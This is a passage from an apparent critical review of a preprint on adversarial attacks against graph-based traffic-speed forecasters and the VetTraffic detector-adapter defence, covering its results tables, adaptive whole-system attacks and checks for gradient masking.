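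Training on the congestion-shaped attack worked much better, except on METR-LA, where it hardly helped Graph WaveNet or STGCN. For the attacks in this table, Zhang gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence, contrary to the first of the five restrictions, to test the defences against the worst case. Perturbations computed on a substitute model did less damage to undefended forecasters, so the proposed attacker could achieve less than the table shows.

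### VetTraffic

VetTraffic adds a detector to a forecaster that has already trained on the congestion-shaped attack. CaV-detect rejects a suspicious window, but VetTraffic still produces a forecast and gives the forecaster extra information about which readings to distrust:

1. For each sensor, compute how far the reading lies from what the sensors upstream and downstream imply, and how abruptly it changes.
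2. A graph network turns these differences into a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1.
3. A small adapter network adjusts the input using the score, the neighbours' average and the differences.
4. The forecaster, whose parameters stay fixed, makes its forecast from the adjusted input:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x + \mathrm{adapter}(x,\ s,\ Px,\ r_{\text{out}},\ r_{\text{in}})$$

Here $Px$ is the neighbours' average, and $r_{\text{out}}$ and $r_{\text{in}}$ are the differences from the downstream and upstream estimates. Replacing a suspicious reading with its neighbours' average would discard information and fail if the attacker had falsified the neighbours too.

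The detector and adapter train together on clean windows and on attacks computed through the complete system. The detector also learns from labels showing which sensors the attack altered. The adapter's output starts at zero, so the system's initial forecasts are identical to those of the adversarially trained forecaster. This preserves clean accuracy only until the first update, although Zhang describes it as a guarantee. Training keeps the version with the lowest error on attacked validation data. The paper reports that clean accuracy did not fall, but its tables list no clean errors for the defended models.

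VetTraffic had a lower error than training on the attack alone in 13 of 15 settings, by between 1% and 25%. It tied on one and did slightly worse on another, both on METR-LA. Zhang treats training on the attack as the strongest baseline, but on PeMS-D4 RDAT protected STTN better than either, so VetTraffic beats the best alternative in 12 settings. On STTN and STAGGCN with PeMS-D4, its lead over training on the attack is at most 0.4 vehicles, which could be chance. (The text gives 6.7 as the largest improvement, but the table shows 9.3 for STAGGCN on METR-LA.)

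In the PEMS-BAY example, training on the attack raised the forecast speed from 31 to 53.9 mph, and VetTraffic raised it to 60.3 mph. The predicted delay over five miles was about 70 seconds with training on the attack and about 34 seconds with VetTraffic.

The traffic-specific differences account for more of the improvement on some datasets than on others. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, a plain detector without them reduced the error from 14.2 to 13.8, while the full version reduced it to 11.8. On PeMS-D4, the plain detector did slightly better than the full one, with an error of 31.2 compared with 32.1.

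In the paper's test, VetTraffic flagged 62 to 100% of attacks and none of the quarter of clean inputs with the lowest speeds. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack is a valid traffic state which a model cannot reject without also rejecting real congestion. If a detector can separate the two this well, the false slowdowns still differ from real ones. A harder test would use the first minutes after a crash, when real speeds drop abruptly and readings from neighbouring sensors differ.

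### Attacking the whole defended system

Testing a defended forecaster with perturbations computed on the undefended model reveals little about its robustness. The tester has to compute a new attack through every component that handles the data, including any filter, detector or adapter, using an objective that rewards avoiding detection.

Zhang ran this test for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion scores low, VetTraffic's error rose from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. This is still below the 14.2 mph of the model without a detector, but the increase removes about three quarters of VetTraffic's lead. The other 14 settings need the same test, since VetTraffic's lead is no larger in many of them.

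Some components, such as a filter that rounds every speed to the nearest 5 mph, have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The tester can run the real filter when computing the forecast but set the filter's derivative to 1 when computing the gradient. Since rounding changes a reading by at most 2.5 mph, this approximation usually gives the attack a useful direction.

### Using an attack the model has not seen

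The second attack in Zhang's evaluation widens the false slowdown to sensors two links from the route, when training had used one. VetTraffic again did better than training on the attack alone in 13 of 15 settings. But the table for wider attacks shows that both defences weaken as the attacker gains sensors (MAE in mph for PEMS-BAY, vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4):

| Reach | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY: attack training | VetTraffic | STGCN, PEMS-BAY: attack training | VetTraffic | Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4: attack training | VetTraffic |
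|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 14.4 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
| 2 links | 16.1 | 13.2 | 25.6 | 22.3 | 38.1 | 33.1 |
| 3 links | 18.8 | 15.3 | 34.8 | 32.8 | 43.2 | 37.0 |

Zhang concludes that detection generalises but training on the attack does not. On STGCN, however, VetTraffic's error grew by a factor of 2.6, about the same as for the other defence, and its lead was smaller at three links than at two. The wider attack also has the same objective as the training attack, so a stricter test would use a different kind of attack, such as false high speeds that hide a real jam, or readings recorded on another day and replayed along the route.

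### Checking that gradients are not merely blocked

Gradient masking, described earlier, can also make a defence look better than it is. To avoid this, Zhang makes VetTraffic differentiable throughout, citing a 2018 paper on the problem by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

As evidence, the preprint reports that the attacked error rose steadily from 5.1 to 23.8 as the number of steps increased from 10 to 80. This suggests that the gradients do help the attack find larger errors, but it also shows that the search had not converged at the default of 40 steps. If these figures are for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, where VetTraffic's error was 11.9 at the default setting, doubling the steps doubled the error. The main comparison would then understate the error under a strong attack, and the ranking of the defences could change.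 A fair comparison would run every attack until more steps no longer increased the error.

Besides comparing PGD with a gradient-free attack such as SimBA, a tester can run two cheap checks:

- Compare direct and transferred attacks. Perturbations computed on a substitute model should do less damage than those computed on the defended model itself. If they do more, the defended model's gradients are misleading.
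- Test the gradient's own prediction. Moving every input by a small step $h$ along its gradient sign should raise the loss by about $h$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If that sum is 40 and $h$ is 0.001, the loss should rise by about 0.04. A much smaller rise, or a fall, means the gradient is unreliable even nearby.

A model can pass these checks and still be of little use under attack, so the tester also needs to compare it with a simple fallback, such as the average speed for the same time of the week. This attacker cannot change that average because it does not depend on today's readings. With VetTraffic, Graph WaveNet still had an error of 26.6 mph on the attacked route in METR-LA. The weekly average would probably be much closer to the true speed, and an operator could switch to it whenever the suspicion scores are high.
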